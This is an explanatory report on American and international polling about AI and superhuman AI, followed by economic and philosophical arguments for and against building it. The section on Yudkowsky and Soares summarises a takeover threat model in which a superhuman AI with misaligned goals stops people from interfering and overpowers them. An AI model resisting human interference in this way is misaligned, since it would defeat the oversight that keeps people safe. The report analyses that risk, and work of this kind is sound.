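The September results on what to do seem to contradict each other. In the Politico poll, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. Days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

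The most likely explanation for the 18-point difference is that many people want to slow down, and will choose a pause if the only alternative is to carry on. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose "slow down," and fewer of them chose to stop. Other differences between the polls, such as whether people spoke to an interviewer or filled in a form, may also have contributed.

None of those three results is about superhuman AI specifically, and a person might well want to keep improving chatbots but never build superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette asked about superhuman AI in its second survey, of 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026, defining it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought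 humans would keep little or no control over it.

In November, Blue Rose Research, which ITIF had accused of asking leading questions, published answers from just over 2,000 adults. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing and that 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all. The 45% is well above the 30% who said "never" in 2025, but the 2025 survey let people ask for proof of safety instead, and some of the 45% would probably have chosen that option.

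### Why 64% and 58% are not a trend

Bryson Gillette found 64% against building superhuman AI in 2025 and 58% in 2026, which looks like a modest softening. Chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The margin of error for a difference between two polls is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two results and n₁ and n₂ the sample sizes. Here that comes to about 3.7 points, or about 5 with a design effect of 2 in both polls, and the gap is 6.

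But the firm surveyed adults in 2025 and registered voters in 2026, and it asked them different questions. The 2025 question offered a range of positions, and the 64% includes everyone who would allow superhuman AI once it was safe. The 2026 question was about companies building it, and a voter who wants proof of safety first could honestly answer either way. The 2025 respondents had also spent several minutes rating benefits and dangers before answering.

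Comparing the 30% who said "never" in 2025 with the 58% opposed in 2026 does not show that opposition nearly doubled, either. The 27% who opposed human-level machines in 2018 are also a poor baseline, because Zhang and Dafoe described a much weaker machine and let people say that they neither supported nor opposed it.

Measuring a trend requires the same pollster to repeat the same question, as Quinnipiac has done on AI in general. In April 2025, 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good and 38% expected the reverse, according to figures cited by the Future of Life Institute. By September 2026, 53% expected more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives and 34% expected the reverse, little changed from March. Americans seem to have become more negative about AI, but most of that change came before the September alarms.

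### What survives a change of wording

No pollster found a majority in favor of continuing as before. Support was highest in the Politico poll, where 31% wanted development to continue. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too fast, 19% thought the pace was about right, and 2% thought it was too slow. In an AP-NORC poll in the autumn, 64% said AI was advancing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

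The prospect of falling behind other countries doesn't seem to change these views much. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The true margin is probably smaller, because few people would object to the word "careful". Quinnipiac's question was tougher because it mentioned a drawback, and 86% still supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

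Support for stopping, by contrast, depends heavily on the alternatives:

| What people could choose | Share for stopping or not building |
|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 21% |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or two other options (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) | 30% |
| Pause, or continue (Politico, September 2026) | 48% |
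| Support or oppose companies building superhuman AI (Bryson Gillette, September 2026) | 58% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 63% |
| Never build superhuman AI, build it only once safe, or go ahead (Bryson Gillette, 2025) | 64% |

The two lowest figures come from questions that offered a way to restrain AI without stopping it. Between a fifth and a third of Americans seem to want a halt to more powerful AI as their first choice, and many others would probably accept one if the alternative were to do nothing. In September, more than two-thirds of likely voters backed a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams.

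The share of people who want a permanent prohibition on superhuman AI is less certain. The best estimate is still the 30% from a 2025 survey, because that survey defined the technology and let people choose between "never" and "not until it is safe." The survey predates the alarms of September 2026, so the share may have changed.

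## Who is for and against, and what changes their minds

Most groups of Americans are uneasy about AI's pace. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 61% to 65% of every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly, as did 68% of women, 58% of men and majorities of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian adults. Groups differ more on whether AI will do good or harm, and young people and Democrats have become noticeably more negative since 2024.

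### Age, sex, party, education and use

Pew draws its panel at random from postal addresses. It asked what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years:

| Group | Positive | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 29 | 14% | 48% | 8% |
| Ages 65 and over | 15% | 35% | 21% |
| Men | 22% | 36% | 12% |
| Women | 11% | 43% | 15% |
| Republicans and leaners | 19% | 37% | 12% |
| Democrats and leaners | 14% | 43% | 13% |
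| Lower income | 14% | 40% | 19% |
| Upper income | 23% | 33% | 8% |

Nearly everyone else expected good and bad effects in equal measure.

Survey results on young people's attitudes conflict. In the table they are the most pessimistic age group, and in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June–July 2026 survey, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. But *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in Pew's June survey the oldest group was the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, at 59%, compared with 55% of the youngest. The table's figures come from the same Pew panel, so the difference probably lies in the questions. A retired person can feel uneasy about AI without having a view on where it will lead, and older people were much more likely to be unsure. Leaving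 out everyone who was unsure cuts the age gap in the table from 13 points to about 8. The remaining gap may exist because a 20-year forecast covers most of a young person's career.

Women were half as likely as men to expect AI to have a good effect on society. Differences in use explain little of this. Women are about as likely as men to use chatbots (47% and 50%), though fewer use them daily (20% of women and 27% of men). Even if daily use made people 15 points more likely to be positive, roughly the gap between heavy and light users in the Annenberg survey, it would account for only about one point of the 11-point difference.

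The party gap is larger when the question mentions the government. In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a report on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, found a much smaller gap, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in favor of strict AI regulation. Democrats can express disapproval of the Trump administration in their answers to the Annenberg question, but not in their answers to the Rutgers one.

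Democrats are also now more likely than Republicans to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal since 2024. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Rutgers found a similar reversal in confidence that AI itself would act in the public interest, which fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The presidency changed parties between the surveys, which probably explains much of the change. If so, some of it could reverse after another election.

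In Pew Research Center's February survey, upper-income adults were twice as likely as lower-income adults to think AI would be good for them personally (34% to 17%). Attitudes seem to differ similarly by education elsewhere. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI*, a survey of 25 countries, found more concern among less educated people in about half of them. Asian Americans were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expected AI to help them (41%) than to harm them (20%), and this held after Pew accounted for age, sex, income and education. The estimate for Asian Americans covers only English speakers.

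The widest gap is between people who use AI and people who don't. In Annenberg's June–July survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. This could be because using AI reassures people, because optimists are more willing to use it, or both. But heavy users were about as likely as non-users to expect a bad effect on jobs (57% and 58%) and privacy (69% and 68%), so any reassurance would have to be about other things. Most heavy users also wanted more regulation (63%, compared with 71% of non-users).

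### Change over time

Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement every year since 2021. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 50% | 52% |

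Almost all of the overall rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The total has been flat since then, but concern has risen 13 points among people under 30 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on surveys with Bentley University, reports a different trend. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The latest rise mostly reversed an earlier improvement, so comparing only the last two years overstates the turn against AI. People under 30 are again the exception. Among them, the share who held this view rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In the last year, the share of them with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose from 29% to 41%, and the share who thought AI would reduce the number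 of American jobs rose from 62% to 75%.

The best evidence on short-term change comes from Annenberg, because 1,241 people answered both its February–March and its June–July surveys. People seem to change their minds faster about local data centers than about AI's effect on the country. Opposition to new data centers in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 17 points for the increase. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, and the interval for that change runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 2.

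The repeated interviews are also evidence against the worry that people make up their opinions on the spot. People's answers about AI's expected effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two waves, whereas random answers would have had a correlation close to zero. Many Americans therefore have a fairly stable outlook on AI in general, though the same may not be true of superhuman AI, which Annenberg did not ask about.

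### How use and distrust can rise together

The Rutgers monitor found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool by August 2026, up from 50% in late 2024. Over the same period the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. The sample came from an online market research firm rather than a random draw, so the levels are less reliable than Pew's, but the change is large.

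The use figure counts everyone who has ever used AI, including people who tried a chatbot once, so it can hardly fall. Pew's figures on whether people use chatbots are better evidence of a habit. They rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though the question changed slightly. Annenberg found that the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% in spring to 16% in summer, though school holidays may explain some of the drop.

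It would be tidy if one set of people were using AI more while another set got angrier, but worry is nearly as common among daily users (48%) as among adults in general (50%). There are several reasons why a person might use AI more and like it less:

- Some have little choice. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI.
- The benefits are often private and the harms public. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said they hurt it. But 40% expected AI to be bad for society, more than the 31% who expected it to be bad for them.
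- People judge help differently from authority. Fewer than one in ten Rutgers respondents would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Around half would keep it out of those decisions completely.

AI users don't seem to understand the technology better than other people do. Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics. In Pew's survey, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than those who had heard a little to expect good effects on society (20% vs. 13%), but almost equally likely to expect bad ones (39% vs. 41%).

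### AI researchers and the public

The newest survey to ask both groups the same questions, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), is small. It compared 76 people who research or develop AI with 212 members of the public, mostly Europeans, who answered in 2025. Among the public, 83% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 46% of the practitioners, and 77% of the public and 51% of the practitioners expected a negative effect in the future.

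The 83% is not a credible estimate for any country's population, because the researchers recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and 30% of their "public" worked in technology. The 37-point gap is more believable than either group's figure, since the two groups were similar in age and region, but people who dislike AI may have been more eager to take part. The practitioners' figure is more surprising. Loakman and Lin suggest that some pessimistic practitioners may stay in the field to steer it toward better uses.

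American experts were much more optimistic about AI than the public in 2024, when Pew surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published on AI alongside its usual panel. daily.dev's *Stanford report highlights growing disconnect between AI insiders and everyone else* reports the shares who expected a positive effect on jobs (73% of experts and 23% of the public), the economy (69% and 21%) and medical care (84% and 44%). It also compares the 56% of experts who expected AI to be good for the country with the 10% of Americans who were more excited than concerned, but those figures come from different questions. A fairer figure for the public is the 16% who, in February 2026, expected AI to have a good effect on society.

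*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found that AI researchers and the American public made similar forecasts about AI that could have experiences of its own, such as pleasure and pain, but disagreed about whether developers should be allowed to build it. The surveys above don't separate these two questions. In May 2024, 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults were asked for the year by which such AI would be 50% likely, and both groups gave a median of 2050. However, 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build it, compared with 17% of researchers, and 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate it immediately, compared with 41% of researchers.

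AI with feelings is not the same as superhuman AI, but this evidence is still useful for understanding how people judge a powerful technology that doesn't yet exist. It suggests that persuading the public of the researchers' forecasts would not settle the argument, because the public and the researchers already agree on the main one.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard talk put the chance of AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment at around 50%. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. People who go to a talk about extinction are likely to be worried already, so the gap is weak evidence about the wider public's views.

 

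### Other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI in Pew's 25-country survey. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries. A median of only 16% were more excited than concerned, and that was not the most common answer in any country. Older people were more worried than younger ones in most countries, so the pessimism of young Americans is not a worldwide pattern. The age gap was sometimes large, as in Greece, where 59% of people aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of those under 35.

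The polling firm Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so people can report both. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that, on average across 32 countries, 51% of people were excited about products and services that use AI and 50% were nervous about them. In Britain, 62% were nervous and 29% were excited, and excitement had dropped 8 points in a year. The share of Britons who saw more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026.

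Hope and worry about AI can also grow at the same time. The share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 55% to 59% between 2024 and 2025, according to daily.dev's summary, while Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that the share who felt nervous rose to 52%.

China is at the other extreme from Britain. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford figures in which over 85% of people polled in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, while fewer than 45% of Americans did. In China Brief's *Survey* of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. But those students are among the people best placed to gain from AI, and online polls in middle-income countries tend to reach richer and more urban people. Asterisk also cautions that optimism and fear can look the same from outside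 in a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. A worker who rushes to learn a new tool may be excited by it or afraid of what happens to those who don't.

These international results don't show whether people want superhuman AI, because they concern AI in daily life or products and services that use it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, is slightly more relevant. It asked respondents whether unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence, but combined their answers with those about jobs, loss of control and voter manipulation into one score for perceived risk.

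American data show why one attitude should not be inferred from the other. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that 43% of people who expected AI to be very good for the country said the government had done too little to regulate it. China's 85% is compatible with strong support for superhuman AI, strong opposition to it, or no opinion.

### What experiments have found

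Critics of AI companies often object to describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks" or "decides," because they expect this language to make people overestimate AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) with 815 Americans from an online panel. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages adapted from news articles and similar material. Half of the main packets used human-like language, and half described the same facts without it. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do," while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them."

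The wording made little or no difference. The researchers compared 13 outcomes, including who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control and whether AI will replace human workers. Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another, favored no effect for 12 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other.

The subject of the texts mattered more. A further 97 of the 815 participants read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a real change, and had less confidence in safety testing, with a factor of 37. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. The safety questions also differed before and after the reading, which may explain some of the drop in confidence.

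The warnings did not clearly change every belief. For beliefs about AI replacing human work, the evidence favored no change over change by a factor of 7. It was inconclusive for beliefs about whether humans might lose control of AI, a central theme of such warnings. Perhaps most participants already had a view on losing control, or 97 people were too few to detect a modest effect.

Some researchers worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination and disinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this by exposing people to accounts of AI as a threat to humanity's existence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these accounts raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, at least in the short run.

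Money and legislative time are more limited than public concern. A parliament that spends a year on the risk of extinction from AI has less time for biased hiring software, even if every voter cares about both. An experiment on individual readers cannot detect that kind of crowding out.

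## Arguments that weigh the benefits of superhuman AI against the danger

At least a third of respondents in the 2025 Future of Life Institute survey saw good reasons both to build superhuman AI and not to build it. Philosophers and economists have tried to weigh those reasons, and their conclusions range from building it soon to banning it for generations. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how likely disaster is, how many people die while the world waits, and whether people not yet born count. These arguments are all about consequences, so they leave out objections based on consent or the loss of meaningful work.

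### The machine that designs better machines

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, made an early case for building. The argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is short:

1. An "ultraintelligent" machine could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
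3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.

Good concluded that a machine exceeding human abilities would lead to an "intelligence explosion" and would be the last thing people needed to invent. He also wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

The best reply is that a machine able to improve itself might do so only slightly. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain then never reaches 20 points, however many redesigns follow. Whether returns shrink that fast is an empirical question. In November 2026, METR found that the abilities useful for AI research were still growing fast, which is some evidence that returns have not shrunk that fast so far.

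Good also attached a condition that people often leave out, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Bookmate's extract from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*). His argument doesn't show that it would be. Opponents of superhuman AI can accept all three steps of the argument and regard the explosion as the main reason not to build it.

### Cures and abundance for people now alive

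Bostrom, a philosopher who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, made the most detailed recent case for building fairly soon. The argument of Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, runs roughly as follows:

1. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades.
2. Superhuman AI that worked as intended could cure diseases, reverse aging and make people much richer.
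3. Most people now alive will probably not get these benefits in time without it.
4. So people now alive should accept a substantial risk of disaster to get it.

Bostrom compares humanity, in deciding whether to build superhuman AI, to a heart patient who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for little gain.

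The third premise is the weakest. Expert-level AI, or AI built only for medicine, might produce many of the same cures without exceeding people at everything. Bostrom accepts that an effective anti-aging treatment from another source could justify waiting much longer for superhuman AI, perhaps 50 years. But he doubts that less advanced AI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. Treatments developed by superhuman AI would presumably need some of those trials too, so its benefits might also arrive later than the argument assumes.

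A cure also doesn't help people who can't get it. A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagined that only about 3,000 billionaires received 1,400-year lives. In that case, average life expectancy for everyone now alive would rise by less than five hours.

### The danger of a mistake that nobody could undo

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who have long worked on the control of superhuman AI, made the most uncompromising case against building in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their reasoning, in brief:

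1. Developers don't write a modern AI's goals into it. They train it until it behaves well, and nobody can reliably read its goals from the billions of numbers that result.
2. Good behavior in training doesn't guarantee good goals. Evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, and people responded by inventing sweeteners with no calories.
3. A superhuman AI with almost any goals other than ours would have uses for the resources people need, and a reason to stop people from interfering.
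4. People would lose that conflict, and nobody would be left to try again.
5. So if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, everyone dies.

As Bostrom describes their position, they want nations to enforce a global treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The ban would have no end date, though they seem to favor building superhuman AI eventually, after a very long delay.

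Critics mostly dispute the inference that because AI could cause disaster, it will. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a 2026 essay that people who don't build AI underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" about it turn out to be wrong. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, replied that Amodei should explain which step in the argument fails and why experience in the lab shows it. That seems a fair demand. If AI is too messy to predict from first principles, that is a reason to lower the estimated risk of disaster from nearly 100%, but not to near zero.

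A shorter argument for waiting holds even if the risk is only moderate. People should wait because extinction is permanent, whereas they can still build superhuman AI later, when they know more about how to control it. Jones (2023) reports in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the economists Acemoglu and Lensman made a similar argument about technology in general, showing that delay can be the best policy when a technology's harms are partly irreversible. In 2025, 34% of Americans took a similar position, saying that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is safe.

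The strongest reply is that waiting also has irreversible consequences. If humanity builds superhuman AI in 2050 instead of 2030, someone who dies in 2040 can't benefit from it. A pause could also become permanent, or another catastrophe could happen before superhuman AI is built. The strength of this reply depends on the estimated risks and benefits, and on whether the choice is about people now alive or humanity as a whole.

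### The gamble in numbers

Suppose people now alive have L0 years left on average without superhuman AI and L1 years if it succeeds. Building it kills everyone immediately with probability p. Building then adds expected years of life when

(1 − p) × L1 > L0, or p < 1 − L0/L1

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. For L1 he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Building then adds expected years at any risk below 97%. All of these numbers are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on the prize:

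| Years left without superhuman AI | Years left if it succeeds | Building adds expected years if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 40 | 80 | 50% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% |

Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk, p, so high that even the first row gives little support for building now. Their dispute with Bostrom is therefore largely about how high p is, at least as far as people now alive are concerned.

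The formula also gives a year in the distant future the same value as next year. If people discount future years by 3% a year, 40 years of remaining life count as about 18 and 1,400 count as about 33, and the threshold falls from 97% to 44%. If life after success is also twice as good, the threshold rises from 44% to 72%.

Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. He adjusts for this by raising the number of years to the power 0.74, a value based on studies of how people value longer lives. This lowers the table's 50% threshold to 40%, but its 97% threshold only to 93%. Those studies provide little evidence about how people would value 1,400-year lives, though, so the adjustment from 97% to 93% is close to a guess.

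Comparing expected years of life also leaves out a difference that many people care about. In this calculation, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the survivors living for 1,400 years. A critic in the online discussion pointed out that most people would find the second outcome monstrous, even though it would leave some people to carry on. Bostrom replied that the simple formula shows when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable.

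### What waiting costs and what it buys

The choice is rarely between now and never. Suppose that 8% of people would die during a ten-year wait and that building today carries a 20% risk. These numbers are also illustrative. Building today gives each person an 80% chance of reaching the long life. Someone who waits must survive the ten years and then the launch, so waiting is better when

0.92 × (1 − p) > 0.80

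This holds if waiting lowers the risk to below about 13%. The calculation leaves out the value of the ten years, which is small compared with 1,400 years.

Bostrom's timing model favors much shorter waits, mainly because it assumes a higher death rate. He converts a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, so 22% of people would die within ten years. Even if a ten-year wait removed the risk from AI completely, only 78% of people would survive the wait, compared with 80% if the AI were built immediately.

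About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is a little under 0.8% of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. Over a decade, that comes to about 8%, which is much closer to reality than 22%. The higher figure comes from assuming a constant death rate for people now alive, which moves many of their deaths into the next few years, although most have decades left.

The difference matters a lot. In Bostrom's model, people should keep waiting until the risk falls to

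p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where m0 is the yearly death rate before superhuman AI, m1 is the rate after it succeeds, and r is how fast safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, r is 0.105. The table applies this formula to a starting risk of 20%:

| What the decision-maker counts | Yearly loss from waiting | Best wait | Risk when built |
|---|---|---|---|
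| Years of life, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% of people | 8 months | 19% |
| Years of life, at the current world death rate | 0.8% of people | 11 years | 6% |
| Only whether humanity survives | 0.1% chance of some other extinction | 29 years | 1% |

Only the first row is Bostrom's own result. The second changes only his death rate and somewhat overstates the best wait, because a population's death rate rises as its members age. The third assumes that successful superhuman AI would end all other extinction risks, and its 0.1% is a guess. Binder (2021) used the same kind of trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, adds that delay tends to raise the total danger if other extinction risks are large compared with the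 risk from AI.

Considering future generations can lengthen the best wait before building superhuman AI from months to decades. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of this paper, although he showed in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. One commenter reran his model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With the same 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Most people probably care enough about their grandchildren to make such a sacrifice, though nobody has asked them about this one.

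The case for waiting also depends on safety research making progress. If the risk never falls, waiting only leads to more deaths, and the choice is between building now and never building. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have a finished system to test. He therefore suggests building the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before putting it into wide use. A company would have to hold back its most valuable product just when its rivals were catching up. The pause would also work only if a dangerous system could be kept and studied safely, which Yudkowsky and Soares would deny.

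### How much risk economic growth is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied the same gamble with money included. His first model supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a small chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Society should keep using it as long as

δ × v(c) < g

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v(c) starts at about 6. With 10% growth and a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, and society should stop once v(c) reaches 10.

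How soon that happens depends on risk aversion (γ). A higher γ means an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, so there is less reason to risk a comfortable life for more money. When γ is 1, v(c) rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before v(c) reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. When γ is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk.

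If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so society should stop using AI immediately rather than after 40 years. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and no expert could measure the difference between them.

His second model has a single risk at the start, and it also lets AI halve the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking:

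| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

People who are at all cautious would accept little extra risk from AI in exchange for abundance. With a risk aversion (γ) of 2, infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, because there is a limit to how much a person can enjoy. Halving the death rate raises it by 24 points. Jones (2025) explains in a set of slides that only the total risk of death matters, whether it comes from cancer or from AI. Respondents in the 2025 survey gave the opposite ranking, placing abundance ahead of ending disease, aging and death.

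In this model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls toward zero, because extinction would destroy an enormous future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk in one version rises above 90%, because all later generations live longer too. But that result assumes society must take the risk now or never. If waiting could reduce the risk, someone who cared that much about the future would wait. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024) extended the model to allow pauses, and in corrected code from August 2025, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

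Estimates of p fall on both sides of these limits. AI researchers' median estimate in 2023 was 5%, almost exactly Jones's limit for a γ of 2 without health benefits. Their mean estimate was 16%, well above that limit but below the 29% limit that applies if AI halves the death rate. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that estimates also varied between groups of experts in a survey from about 2012–13. The average probability of existential catastrophe was 24% among people at a conference on AGI and 8% among the most-cited AI researchers. These estimates are high enough to justify spending a lot to make superhuman AI safer, though they can't settle whether to build it.

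Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce this risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. In some of the scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid a long-run extinction risk that looks almost negligible.

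Both Bostrom and Jones imply that poor people should be more willing to risk building superhuman AI, since they have less to lose, and Bostrom says the same of old and sick people. American polls about AI in general don't clearly show this pattern, since poorer people are less hopeful about AI than richer ones and the evidence on age is mixed. Poorer people may doubt that the benefits would reach them, or care about more than their own life expectancy.

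### "A rival will build it anyway"

Some people who accept that superhuman AI is dangerous still want their own company or country to build it:

1. If we stop, a rival will build it anyway.
2. The rival will be less careful, or will use it against us.
3. So stopping would leave the danger in place and make us weaker.
4. So we should build it first.

This argument works only if its first premise is close to certain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we would run a 20% risk of disaster and the rival a 30% risk. If the rival is sure to go ahead, building first is safer, provided that our success stops the rival from building a dangerous system later. But if there is only a 50% chance that the rival goes ahead after we stop, the overall risk falls to 15%, and stopping is safer. The break-even point is a two-thirds chance. The calculation leaves out the benefits of success and the harm of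 being dominated by a rival, which might change the answer. It also leaves out the incentive that racing gives both sides to skimp on safety.

Each side also sees the other's work as part of the evidence that they are in a race. If both sides wait ten years and the risk falls by 10% a year, it drops from 20% to 7%, so both might prefer waiting together to racing. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, winning the race brings no benefit, because the winner dies along with everyone else. Being almost certain of a rival would then be a reason to seek a treaty rather than to build first.

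Supporters of building answer that such a treaty would fail or do harm. Bostrom warns that signatories might cheat in secret, work might move to less cooperative countries or to the military, and governments might create an oppressive system to enforce the ban. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, so progress afterward would be sudden and harder to control. A critic in the online discussion replied that controlling large data centers is no harder than controlling nuclear material. That may be true for now, but better algorithms would let developers do the same work with fewer chips. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have good reason to include research on algorithms in their ban, but governments would find that part much harder to enforce without intruding on ordinary research.

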